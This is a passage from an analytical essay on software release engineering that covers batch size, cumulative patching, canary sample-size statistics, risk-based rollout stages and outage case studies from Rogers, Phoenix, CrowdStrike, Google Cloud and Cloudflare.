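This evidence is correlational because Facebook had no comparison group releasing the same code in large bundles, and Savor and colleagues acknowledge that they can only hypothesise about causes. Still, the records show that a large firm could release very often without a matching rise in serious failures. Facebook also released in stages, first to its own employees and some outside users, so its results reflect limited exposure as well as small changes.

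OANDA's experience comes closer to a controlled comparison. The company supplied its trading software to several large banks whose policies did not allow continuous updates, so each bank release contained thousands of changes. Savor and colleagues found failures in these releases significantly harder to trace than failures in OANDA's own small releases, even though engineers can in principle find one bad change among 4,000 with twelve tests. The bank releases also needed much more testing, and developers resented repairing code that was several generations old. Bugs that irritated a bank's customers could go unfixed for many months if the bank considered them non-critical.

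This is better evidence about bundling than Facebook's trend lines because the banks and OANDA used the same code base. But it is OANDA's own account and gives no failure counts for the bank releases. The banks also ran customised copies on their own equipment. OANDA kept no database of failures even for its own service, so Savor and colleagues assumed that a critical failure had occurred whenever developers deployed the same software again within 48 hours. This method could also count harmless follow-up deployments as failures.

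Achieving low fixed costs took substantial engineering work. About 5% of Facebook's engineers worked on the tools for continuous deployment, compared with 15% at the much smaller OANDA. OANDA spent two years perfecting deployment for its trading systems, but it never streamlined its database structure changes, which stayed "ad hoc and full of fear". The same organisation can therefore have a low *c* for one kind of change and a high *c* for another.

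By 2017, Facebook's releases were frequent but no longer small. InfoQ (2017) reported that the company released tens to hundreds of code changes together every few hours. If 1% of changes were faulty, a bundle of 100 would have a 63% chance of containing a fault. If the chance of a critical fault were 0.04% per change, roughly the slope of Facebook's earlier trend line, the bundle would have about a 4% chance of containing one. An organisation that can tolerate minor faults until the next release, a few hours later, can use much larger bundles than one that must withdraw the whole release for any fault.

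In 2011 Mozilla began releasing major versions of Firefox every six weeks, much more often than before. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the switch. Under the faster schedule, users did not encounter significantly more bugs after a release, and developers fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after users started it. This study is also correlational, since other things about Firefox and its users changed during the same period. It gives no sign that smaller, faster releases made the browser much worse, but the earlier crashes make it hard to call the switch a clear improvement.

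### Surveys and AI-assisted coding

DORA has the broadest evidence for small batches because it surveys many organisations. It reports that working in small batches "predicts" better software delivery and organisational performance, meaning that the survey answers are correlated. Respondents describe their own teams, and teams that can release small changes probably also have good automated tests and software that divides easily into parts, either of which could explain the better results.

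DORA also advises against writing changes in small pieces and then regrouping them for testing or release. Regrouping can cancel the benefit of small changes, because developers don't learn how a change behaves until the whole group moves on. Facebook's later system also regrouped changes, but it delayed feedback by hours, while OANDA's bank customers delayed it by months.

AI coding tools have made the question more pressing because they can write large blocks of code quickly, and large changes are hard to review. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed software professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025. It found that 95% of respondents relied on AI and 30% had little or no trust in AI-generated code. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) summarises the result as higher throughput, often with reduced stability. He told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved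 before stability.

DORA found that teams working in small batches got more benefit from AI, including better product performance, and it recommends small batches to counter the instability. That advice is plausible, since a reviewer can check 50 lines more thoroughly than 5,000. But DORA did not assign teams their batch sizes, so the survey can't show that changing batch size alone would make a team more stable.

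More recent figures suggest that some of the early trouble has eased. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. It appeared in a newsletter from CircleCI, which sells the service that performs such runs. At the start of the year, developers were struggling with oversized AI-written changes and broken builds. By August, the success rate on main branches, the shared code from which teams usually release, had recovered from a five-year low. But most teams were not delivering any faster, and the typical daily number of runs on unfinished side branches had risen 40% since the first quarter. These figures cover builds, not deployments or failures in use, and they don't establish that smaller changes caused the recovery.

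### Why Microsoft stopped offering separate patches

In 2016, Microsoft moved from individual patches to bundled updates for Windows 7 and 8.1. Customers had been able to choose which patches to install, but Microsoft (2016) announced that from October it would replace the individual patches with a Monthly Rollup of security and reliability fixes. Each rollup would include the previous one, and Microsoft planned to add older patches until a single installation could bring a machine fully up to date. Organisations could instead install a smaller bundle of only that month's security fixes, but they could no longer get the patches individually.

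Someone who can accept or refuse each of twelve patches can end up with any of 4,096 different systems. With thirty patches there are more than a billion, too many for any company to test. Microsoft's announcement *Further simplifying servicing models for Windows 7 and Windows 8.1* listed the resulting problems, including dependency errors, lower-quality updates and more complicated testing for businesses. Some customers ran into faults that already had a patch, because the patch had limited distribution and was hard to find.

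Bergson (2016) explains in *A Bit About the Windows Servicing Model*, a Microsoft blog post, that Microsoft tested updates on fully patched machines before release, while a typical customer's PC had only some of the patches. A new patch could pass every test at Microsoft and then fail on a customer's PC because an older patch was missing. Many organisations had installed the essential security fixes but only some of the others, according to Microsoft's *Overview of Windows as a service*, and a cumulative update keeps their machines closer to the versions that Microsoft has tested.

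The model earlier in this section treats the chance of a fault as fixed, but for Windows it depended on what else was on the machine. Microsoft reduced the number of untested combinations and accepted worse consequences when a fault did get through. As Bergson explains, a customer can't remove one bad patch without removing the whole rollup, including its sound security fixes. A customer who needs a workaround has to open a support case with a business justification.

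Microsoft's explanation of the risk is convincing, but these posts don't include failure rates from before and after the change. Some customers were unhappy with the new system. Mackie (2018), in *Microsoft Tries To Clarify Its Windows 10 Patching Model*, reported on an open letter to the company from Susan Bradley, the moderator of a mailing list for people who manage patches. Her surveys found broad discontent with Microsoft's patch releases among IT professionals and the public. The surveys were informal, so they can't show how common the discontent was or how often updates failed.

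The Windows case is a stronger argument against optional changes than against small ones. If every machine receives the same twelve patches in the same order, only thirteen states are possible, including the one before the first patch. An online service can enforce that order on its own servers. Microsoft could not enforce it on customers' machines, so it included the earlier patches in each new update. Small releases can work the same way if each one includes all earlier changes.

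### A fixed monthly patch day

The patches come together because updates are cumulative, and they come monthly because each update makes some work for customers however many patches it contains. Microsoft has said it updates over one billion devices each month. For a business with thousands of them, each update means testing, restarts and calls to the help desk. If the business knows the date well in advance, it can schedule staff for this work.

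Microsoft publishes its mandatory security updates on the second Tuesday of each month. Since April 2023, it has aimed to release an optional preview of the non-security changes planned for the following month in the fourth week. Microsoft says this gives organisations about two weeks to try the changes before they become part of a mandatory update. Companies in a testing programme can start testing the security fixes three weeks before their mandatory release.

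The fixed date also delays some fixes. Second Tuesdays are four or five weeks apart, so a fix that is ready the day after one could wait more than a month. For an urgent vulnerability or fault, Microsoft issues an update outside the normal schedule, called an out-of-band release. These releases are also cumulative, so a machine that needs one urgent fix also receives the earlier fixes it has missed.

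## Setting the size and length of each stage

After deciding what goes into an event, engineers must choose how many users get it at each stage and how long to wait between stages. Smaller stages limit the damage from a fault but take longer to reveal it.

Before the first user gets the new version, the engineers should write down five decisions:

1. Who is in the first group. A random sample of everyone who will eventually get the change is a good default, with a control group of the same size on the old version.
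2. What to measure. The list should cover lost business as well as technical faults, for example the shares of sessions that crash, fail at login or end in an order.
3. How long the soak period lasts. It has to be long enough to collect the sessions the statistics require, and also long enough for slow faults to develop.
4. Which result stops the rollout. If nobody sets the limit beforehand, anyone who wants the release to go ahead can argue that a bad figure is harmless.
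5. Who can stop it, and how. The people on duty need the authority to stop without calling a meeting. They also need a way to reach the machines that still works if the release breaks the network.

Pritchard and colleagues' model suggests that deployment should not start while internal testers are still finding defects quickly, because many more probably remain.

### A five-day schedule from Uber

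Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a method they developed at Uber, the ride-hailing company. They give an example schedule as a template for engineers to adapt, rather than a record of a real release. A new feature reaches 1% of US users of one version of the Android app on the first day, 5% on the second, 20% on the third, 50% on the fourth and everyone on the fifth, unless monitoring raises an alarm.

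The control group grows in step with the treated group, from 1% to 50%. Everyone else keeps the old version, and the engineers leave their data out of the comparison, which excludes 98% of users on the first day. A control group that doesn't grow in step can give a false result. Suppose the service with twelve waiting changes has an error rate of 1% on Fridays and 2% on Saturdays, and the new version doesn't affect either rate. The engineers give the new version to 1% of sessions on Friday and 50% on Saturday, and compare it with all the other sessions. Nearly all the new version's sessions fall on Saturday, so its combined error rate is 1.98%, while the old version's is 1.34%, an example of Simpson's paradox. With a control group of 1% on Friday and 50% on Saturday, both rates are 1.98%.

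On the fifth day, no control group remains, so the engineers can compare the new version only with earlier data. This makes a small fault much harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### How many sessions a canary needs

Suppose the new payment page charges the customer twice in one session out of 10,000. If *f* is the share of sessions with the fault, the chance that it occurs at least once in *m* sessions is

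1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

If a bug double-charges one session in 10,000, a 1% canary that receives 10,000 of the service's million daily sessions has about a 63% chance of at least one double charge on the first day. More than a third of the time, the engineers would see none and move to the next stage. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they need about 30,000 sessions, or three days. In general, a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects a fraction *f* of sessions requires about 3/*f* sessions.

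This calculation assumes that the engineers will recognise the fault from a single case. That is realistic for double charges if a program checks for them, but many faults only add to errors that already occur. If 1.0% of sessions fail anyway, the canary has about 100 failures a day, and on roughly one day in three, chance alone moves that number by ten or more. If a fault raises the error rate to 1.1%, it adds ten failures a day, which looks the same as ordinary daily variation.

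To detect a rise of *d* above an existing error rate *p*, the engineers need approximately

sessions per group = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

The 16 comes from two conventional standards. At 5% significance, a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the two versions are equally good. At 80% power, it detects a real rise of size *d* 80% of the time. With *p* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.001, each group needs about 158,000 sessions, which a 1% canary would take 16 days to collect. Detecting a rise half as large would take four times as many sessions.

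The table applies these formulas to one day at each of Uber's percentages.

| Share on the new version | Sessions in a day | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault | Detectable rise from a 1.0% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 10,000 | 63% | To about 1.4% |
| **5%** | 50,000 | 99.3% | To about 1.18% |
| **20%** | 200,000 | Over 99.99% | To about 1.09% |
| **50%** | 500,000 | Over 99.99% | To about 1.06% |

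Engineers need 158,000 sessions to detect a small fault, whether the update is at 1% or 20% exposure, and the fault will cause about 158 of those sessions to fail. Collecting that many sessions takes 16 days at 1% and 19 hours at 20%, so staying at 1% doesn't protect users from the fault any better than moving to 20%.

The small first stage is meant to catch severe faults. If the new version makes 20% of sessions fail and the engineers take an hour to react, about 83 sessions fail in a 1% stage, compared with about 1,700 in a 20% stage. It therefore makes sense to check for severe faults at 1%, move on fairly soon, and look for small rises in the error rate during the larger stages.

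### Checking the results every hour

The sample sizes above assume that the engineers look at the results once, at the end. In practice they check constantly so that they can stop a bad release early, and every check adds another chance of a false alarm. If they tested each hour's sessions separately at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day would be 71%. If they tested the running total each hour, the chance would be lower because the results overlap, but it would still be about a quarter after one day and about 40% after a week. Each false alarm holds up a sound release, and after several, people stop taking alarms seriously.

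A sequential test allows for repeated checks. Zhao and colleagues use one that tracks the ratio of how well the data fit a real difference between the groups to how well they fit no difference. Because the size of any difference is unknown beforehand, the test averages over many possible sizes. The ratio starts at 1. If the two versions are equally good, its expected value stays at 1 however much data arrives, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If engineers raise the alarm only when the ratio reaches 20, they can check as often as they like and keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole rollout at 5% or less.

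Checking repeatedly requires a stricter standard at each check. An ordinary test raises the alarm when the difference between the groups exceeds 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. Under Uber's formula, the limit never falls below about three standard errors. Zhao and colleagues' approximation gives about 250,000 sessions per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, compared with 158,000 for a single test. The engineers can stop much sooner if the fault is worse, since detecting a rise to 2% takes only about 3,700 sessions, which a 1% canary collects in nine hours.

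These formulas all assume that sessions are independent, but one person may have many. Ten crashes in a day on one customer's old phone are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. When Zhao and colleagues ignored this, their sequential test raised too many false alarms. To correct for this, they divide the users at random into ten parts and recalculate the average ten times, leaving out a different part each time. The spread of the ten results shows how much the average varies. With this correction, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% on a week of Uber's data, even with 168 hourly tests.

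### Choosing the next stage by risk

Without an alarm, the new version may be sound, or the sample may still be too small to show a fault. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a separate rule to decide how far to expand. The engineers choose a loss they can tolerate, *C*, and a small probability, *R*. The rule then gives the largest next stage for which the chance of losing *C* or more is no greater than *R*.

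Say the loss is in customers' orders and *R* is 10%. After each stage, the engineers estimate the new version's effect on the share of sessions that end in an order, *m*, and the uncertainty of that estimate, *s*. The total number of sessions that can have used the new version by the end of the next stage is then

*N* = *C*/(1.28*s* − *m*)

The 1.28 comes from the normal distribution, in which a result falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average 10% of the time.

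For the service with twelve changes, suppose 20% of sessions normally end in an order and the engineers can tolerate 1,000 lost orders. After a day at 1%, the canary and control groups have the same order rate, so *m* is zero, but *s* is still 0.57 percentage points. The formula gives a total of about 138,000 sessions. The canary has already received 10,000, which leaves about 128,000 for the next day's stage, or 13% of traffic. If the canary's order rate had been half a percentage point lower, the next stage could be only 7%. If the groups continue to show no difference, later stages can grow to about 37% and then 47%, because *s* shrinks as data arrives.

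This example uses only the new data. Uber's version also starts with an assumption about the feature's effect, which engineers can make pessimistic to keep the early stages small. The rule never takes exposure above 50%. The last step, from 50% to everyone, depends on whether the engineers have enough data to detect the smallest harm they care about.

Zhao and colleagues compared this rule with two fixed schedules and with a power-based rule, which sets each stage by the sample needed to detect a chosen effect. They took a week of data from a feature that had caused no harm and randomly split its users 200 times. They ran another 200 trials with an artificial fault averaging 5% of the measure.

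| How engineers set the stages | Hours to detect the fault | Hours to full release with no fault | Faulty trials over the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%** | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| **Fixed: 1%, 10%, 20%, 50%** | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| **Power-based** | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| **Risk-based** | 44 | 52 | 12% |

All four detected the fault in at least 97% of trials and raised false alarms in no more than 1.5%. On Uber's data, the risk-based rule was faster than the slower fixed schedule in both situations and exceeded the loss limit no more often. On simulated data it was also faster, but it exceeded the limit in about 10% of trials, compared with 5% for the slower schedule. This is expected because the rule gains speed by using up the risk that engineers allow it. Zhao and colleagues tested only one feature with one choice of settings, and they note that the ranking could change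 with others. They recommend starting with a fixed schedule because it is easy to set up and understand, and they say it is safe enough for most business purposes.

Pritchard and colleagues also tried letting software learn when to move to the next stage, using a record of 136 defects. For the same delivery time, its choices led on average to about 2.8 times as much downtime as the best fixed waiting times. Those waiting times are a demanding standard, because the researchers found them by trying thousands of combinations on the complete record.

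### Finding which of many rollouts caused a fault

A control group lets Uber's engineers trace a fault to one feature. Tracing a fault to one change is harder for a cloud operator that updates many parts of its machines at the same time. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that Microsoft built to monitor rollouts in Azure, its cloud service. Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters received several in one day. Hardware and network faults unrelated to the deployments also occurred constantly.

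Azure's updates go through a test environment, canary regions and pilot regions before they reach production. There they start in a lightly loaded region, continue to heavier ones, and finish with one half of Azure's paired regions and then the other. Throughout this process, Gandalf compares faults with updates in four steps:

1. It groups error messages into fault types and uses the previous 30 days to forecast how often each type should occur. A count more than four standard deviations from the forecast is an anomaly.
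2. It compares times. A fault counts against every component that received an update on the same machine beforehand. The weight is 8 if the update came within the previous hour, 4 within a day, 2 within three days and 1 for anything earlier. Faults in the three days before an update count in that component's favour, because the update can't have caused them.
3. It compares places. If 100 machines have the fault and only 40 of them received a certain update, Gandalf rules that update out, because the required share is 80%.
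4. It estimates the damage from the numbers of machines, clusters and customers affected, and decides whether to stop the rollout. Microsoft trained this step on past deployments that its engineers had judged.

A quick analysis runs every five minutes on faults that occur within an hour of an update. A slower one runs hourly and covers 30 days, so it can find faults that take longer to appear.

Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures over eight months of 2018 in updates to the machines that run customers' work. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 92.4%, and its recall, the share of real problems it caught, was 100%. The 100% recall means that no bad rollout caused a high-severity outage, so Gandalf could have missed smaller faults.

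For updates to the services that manage those machines, Gandalf's reported precision is 94.9% and its reported recall is 99.8%. The recall figure looks too high. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults, so it caught 37 of 39 real faults, or 94.9%. The reported 99.8% is close to the share of all 1,200 deployments in which Gandalf missed no faults.

Of the rollouts that Gandalf stopped, 99.2% had not yet reached production. Some customers use the pilot regions, so they may still have been affected. Deployment across the fleet also took less than half as long as before, when managers exchanged long emails with other teams to clear each suspicious alert. These are Microsoft's own before-and-after figures, and other improvements in the same period may have contributed.

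Gandalf can still attribute a fault to the wrong update. In one case, a faulty update deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until a customer updated an operating system that needed the folder. Gandalf attributed the fault to the customer's update.

### What early stages can miss

The statistics above apply only to users like those in the canary. If a fault affects only an old type of phone and the first group is the company's own staff, who all have new phones, even a million clean sessions won't reveal it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a feature that engineers test in a couple of cities and then release to all cities. A random sample avoids this problem, but it may contain very few of the rarer users. If one session in 1,000 comes from the old phone, a 1% canary has about ten such sessions a day. The engineers may need to add rarer users to the early stages deliberately.

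An update to Azure's disk service had passed the canary and pilot regions when Gandalf stopped it in a region in southern France, where it had exposed a compatibility bug in another component. Only a late stage could have revealed this fault. Because the rollout was still going region by region, the fault affected only three customer subscriptions. Li and colleagues observe that release managers usually assume an update is high quality once it has passed the pilot regions.

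Short stages can miss faults that develop slowly. In another Azure case, machines in the canary regions crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update to their network software. The upgrade script had missed one hardware revision, leaving old firmware with a new driver. On Uber's five-day template, a fault that takes 72 hours to develop would appear in the first 1% of users just as the new version reached 50%. The soak period should therefore depend on how the system is used as well as on the number of sessions. If a service sends invoices at the end of each month, a week-long soak in the middle of the month won't test invoicing, however many people visit.

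Some faults depend on the total load. Suppose the database behind the service runs at 60% of its capacity, and the new version makes twice as many requests per session. The load would be 60.6% with a 1% canary, 72% at a 20% stage, 90% at a 50% stage and 120% at full release, when the database would fail. All the earlier stages could pass with no errors. Engineers can find this fault on the first day if they measure requests per session for the new version and multiply by the total number of sessions.

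Finally, success in the early stages can make people less careful. When Gandalf stopped an update to Azure's computing service in the canary regions, the team relied on past experience and said the failures were unrelated to their update, and the release manager asked to bypass the stop. Gandalf stopped the rollout again in the pilot regions. The team then investigated properly and found their update was at fault. They had a fix in place by the time customers in the pilot regions reported problems.

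### The sixth phase at Rogers

At Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, early success lowered the official risk rating. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for the Canadian telecommunications regulator, examines the outage of 8 July 2022, when more than 12 million customers lost service and many could not call 9-1-1.

Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases over several weeks, and the first five had gone well. In the sixth, staff deleted a filter from some routers to tidy up the configuration. The filter had limited how much routing information these routers passed to the core routers, which direct all of the company's traffic. Without it, the core routers received far more information than they could process and began to fail within two minutes. An overload limit on the core routers could have prevented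 the failure, but they had none.

Rogers rated the start of the upgrade as high risk. Its algorithm took earlier successes into account, so it rated later changes as medium risk and the one that caused the outage as low risk. The low rating meant staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval. Xona Partners found that this rating went against industry practice, which treats such routing changes as high risk.

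Five successes in a row are weak evidence of safety, even when the steps are identical. If each step had a 45% chance of failing, all five would still succeed about 5% of the time. The phases at Rogers were different changes, so success in one was little evidence that the next would succeed. The phases also didn't limit exposure as a canary does, because all customers depended on the same core network and a fault in it could reach everyone at once.

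Rogers then had trouble reversing the change. Remote staff normally reached the routers over the core network, so the outage locked them out, and the company had to send people to the sites. Many employees could not phone each other until Rogers distributed SIM cards from other operators. Staff had also made several changes in the same overnight window, which made it hard to decide which one to undo. Staff took about 14 hours to find the cause.

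Xona Partners recommended limiting the number of changes in one window and giving staff a separate way into the network. Rogers has since built a separate management network and adopted a new risk algorithm, which would have rated the change as high risk.

### Two waves for Canada's Phoenix pay system

The Phoenix pay system replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 Canadian government employees in 101 departments and agencies. The original plan was cautious, with a pilot in one department and then two waves seven months apart. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, dropped most of these precautions.

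In 2012, the contractor, IBM, estimated the cost at $274 million, but the approved budget was $155 million. The managers did not ask for more money. Among other savings, they removed or postponed more than 100 pay functions and cut the gap between the waves to two months.

In June 2015, the managers of the Phoenix pay system cancelled its pilot, which would have run Phoenix in real conditions while the old system continued to pay people. They cancelled it because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable, and there was no time to reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. Those defects were a reason to delay the launch.

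Other testing was also incomplete. The Auditor General of Canada reviewed 111 of the functions planned for launch and found 30 missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. Less than two weeks before the launch, the consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system in parallel. The managers went ahead without considering the advice.

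The first wave of Canada's Phoenix pay system, on 24 February 2016, covered 34 departments and agencies, a third of the total. The other 67 followed on 21 April. This 57-day soak period was too short for an organisation so slow to recognise faults. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems*, the department responsible for Phoenix took four months to recognise that there were serious pay problems, by which time both waves were complete.

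The auditors later calculated that 30% of employees had errors in their 6 April pay, two weeks before the remaining departments moved in the second wave. If the managers had set a limit on wrong payments and checked the first wave against it, they would have had a clear reason to stop.

The size of the second wave was also a problem, one the managers could have calculated. Phoenix was part of a plan to centralise pay for 46 departments in one office, where 460 advisers already held the files of 92,000 employees. By July 2015, the department knew that each adviser could handle about 150 files, or 69,000 in total. It still planned to transfer another 92,000 because it assumed Phoenix would let each adviser handle 400. A small first group could not have put that load on the office, but the managers could have tested the assumption by waiting until the advisers were keeping up with the files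 they already had. By June 2017, uncorrected overpayments and underpayments totalled more than $520 million.

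## Deciding which urgent changes may go to everyone at once

A rollout that takes several days is too slow for some changes. When a software maker publishes a fix for a security flaw, attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Security companies therefore want to send out new defences within minutes.

Many of these defences are data, not program code. A firewall is a program that inspects incoming traffic, but its blocking rules are usually in a separate file that the operator can replace without changing the program. The same is true of configuration settings and policy data, such as limits on how much each customer may use.

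Operators often release new software in stages but send new data, such as settings and security rules, to every machine at once. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, did this until recently. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), new software went first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans, while a new security rule reached 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare sent data this quickly partly to counter attackers, but also because customers expect a changed setting to work straight away and a limit on a customer's worldwide use has to be the same in every region.

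But bad data can stop a program just as bad code can. This caused major outages at CrowdStrike in July 2024, at Google Cloud in June 2025, and at Cloudflare in November and December 2025.

### CrowdStrike's missing input

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' computers. The program on each computer, called a sensor, reads "channel files" that describe signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a new channel file to Windows sensors "as part of regular operations", according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

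The file belonged to a new category meant to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The Hacker News (2024) traced the crash to a mismatch between CrowdStrike's checking program, which worked with 21 inputs, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 to the part that interpreted the file. The new file required a comparison with the 21st input, so it passed the check and then crashed customers' machines. Earlier files had not required that comparison, so the mismatch had done no harm.

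About 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1% of the total, but it included machines at hospitals and airlines. Recovery took days because many devices kept restarting and crashing, and a computer in that state can't reliably download a corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of sensors were back online by 24 July. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) put the figure for 29 July at about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation.

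CrowdStrike promised to release later channel files in stages, starting with a canary, and to give customers more control over when they receive them. Customers could already choose to run an older version of the sensor, but that choice did not cover channel files.

### Blank fields at Google Cloud

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check customers' requests against their usage limits. On 29 May 2025, Google added code to it for extra checks. According to a copy of Google's report posted by Ventrata, a customer, the code went out region by region but never ran during the rollout, because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. The staged rollout therefore tested installing the code but not running it. The new code also had no feature flag and no way to handle a missing value.

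On 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds, according to Google's report as quoted in Willison (2025). Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region when it tried to use the missing value.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had a "red-button" switch ready within 40 minutes to bypass the faulty check, Cyber Security News reported. Most regions recovered within two hours, but the policy database in us-central1 became overloaded and recovery there took much longer, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. Google promised to spread such data incrementally in future, even when it has to be the same worldwide, and to let requests through if the check itself fails.

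### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare scores each request by how likely it is to come from an automated program, or bot. The model that calculates the scores uses a file of "features", or traits of a request. Cloudflare generated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network because the people behind malicious bots change tactics quickly.

On 18 November 2025, engineers were gradually changing access permissions on the database that produced the file. On the updated parts of the database, the query that listed the features also returned duplicates from a second set of tables. Cloudflare's routing software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file contained more than 200, and the software failed. Cloudflare (2025) says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the published figures don't fully explain how it passed the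 limit.

The permissions change was itself rolled out in stages, but the stages didn't limit the damage because any updated part of the database could produce a file for the entire network. They also made the fault harder to diagnose. The query ran every five minutes, sometimes on an updated part and sometimes on an old one, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence. The outage, Cloudflare's worst since 2019, began at about 11:20 UTC. Engineers put back an earlier file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. All systems were normal by 17:06.

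Cloudflare was still working on the remedies when the second outage occurred on 5 December. That week, a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, had become public. To protect customers who used React, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a change that let its firewall inspect up to 1 megabyte of each request, up from 128 kilobytes.

During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool then and it didn't affect customers, so they turned it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. They used an emergency mechanism for disabling faulty rules, which nobody had applied before to a rule that runs another set of rules. The older version of the routing software skipped the rule correctly but then tried to read its results, which didn't exist. Cloudflare (2025) says this bug had gone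 undetected for many years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP (web) traffic.

### Small edits and urgent channels

In all four outages, a data change made many machines run the same faulty code for the first time, and they failed together. The edits were small: an extra comparison, some blank fields, duplicate rows in a list, and disabling an unused tool. The size of an edit therefore does not reliably predict the size of the failure it could cause. A reviewer learns more by asking which code the change will run for the first time, and on how many machines at once.

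None of the changes that caused these failures was urgent either. CrowdStrike's file was a routine release, and Google's was an update to usage limits. Cloudflare's November file was a regular refresh that went wrong because of a permissions change. In December, the urgent protection against the React flaw went out in stages, while the optional change to the testing tool went to everyone at once. The changes that caused the failures skipped staging because they went through channels built for speed. Operators can avoid this by requiring a reason for each change that skips staging, instead of exempting all configuration or all threat data from it.

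### Comparing delay with simultaneous failure

For a change that really is urgent, the operator has to weigh two losses:

loss from delay = customers × hourly chance of attack × average delay in hours × cost of an attack

loss from a bad push = chance of a bad push × customers × cost of an outage per customer

In this invented example, a security company has 10,000 customers. A successful attack costs a customer $50,000, and an outage costs a customer $2,000. One update in 1,000 contains a fault that causes an outage for every customer who receives it. Sending an update to everyone at once therefore has an expected outage loss of $20,000.

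If the company deploys in stages, it updates 1% of its customers first and catches nine in ten faulty updates at that stage, while the tenth reaches everyone. This cuts the expected outage loss to about $2,200, but customers are unprotected while they wait for the update. If the company adds customers at an even pace, the average wait is half the length of the rollout. The table gives the total expected loss per update.

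| Hourly chance of a successful attack on an unprotected customer | Everyone at once | Stages over 30 minutes | Stages over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 1,000,000** | $20,000 | $2,300 | $8,200 |
| **1 in 10,000** | $20,000 | $14,700 | $602,000 |
| **1 in 1,000** | $20,000 | $127,000 | $6 million |

A 24-hour rollout is better than sending the update to everyone at once only if the hourly chance of attack is below about 1 in 340,000. For a 30-minute rollout, the threshold is about 1 in 7,000. A very short rollout may therefore be the best choice for many security updates.

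The answer also depends on the other figures. If one update in 100 were faulty, sending an update to everyone would cost $200,000, and the 30-minute rollout would cost less, about $147,000, even in the bottom row. If only one in 10,000 were faulty, sending an update to everyone would cost $2,000 and would be the best choice in the middle row.

The number of customers doesn't affect the comparison as long as the outage cost per customer stays the same. That cost probably rises in a very large outage, because repair staff can't reach everyone and a hospital can't send patients to its neighbour if both have lost their computers. If it rose from $2,000 to $20,000, the 30-minute rollout would again be the better choice in the bottom row.

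The chance of attack is hard to estimate in the first hours after a flaw becomes public. An operator can estimate the chance of a bad push from its own history, but as the Rogers outage showed, past successes are weak evidence that a different kind of change will be safe. CrowdStrike's July file differed from earlier files, and that difference caused the crashes.

The table also assumes that a 30-minute rollout catches as many faults as a 24-hour one. That is reasonable for faults like these four, which appeared almost as soon as the data arrived, but a 30-minute rollout would miss a fault that takes a day to develop.

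### Stopping a bad push early

Even a few minutes' delay could have helped Cloudflare in December. According to its timeline, engineers made the change at 08:47, it had reached the whole network by 08:48, and automatic alerts led them to declare an incident at 08:50. If the change had gone to only 1% of servers for the first five minutes, the alerts would probably have come before it spread further. Every affected website was returning errors for nearly all requests, so the fault would have been obvious in a small sample, provided the sample included servers with the older software and customers with the relevant firewall rules.

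An alarm also has to stop the rollout. In November, an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic. But Cloudflare continued to create and distribute new feature files until 14:24, because engineers had to find out which part of the system was at fault. An automatic halt on recent changes can take effect before anyone understands the cause.

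Another protection is to have each machine keep the last known good version of a file and continue using it if it can't read the new one. In November, Cloudflare's servers could have kept using the old feature file, and customers would have had slightly outdated bot scores instead of an outage. In the worked comparison, this would make sending updates to everyone far less risky by reducing the harm from a bad push.

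This works only if the machine can detect that the file is bad. During the November outage, Cloudflare's older routing software gave every request a bot score of zero without reporting an error, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. A machine that checks only whether it can read the file would have accepted this one. To catch such faults, operators still need to deploy in stages and monitor results such as the share of visitors blocked.

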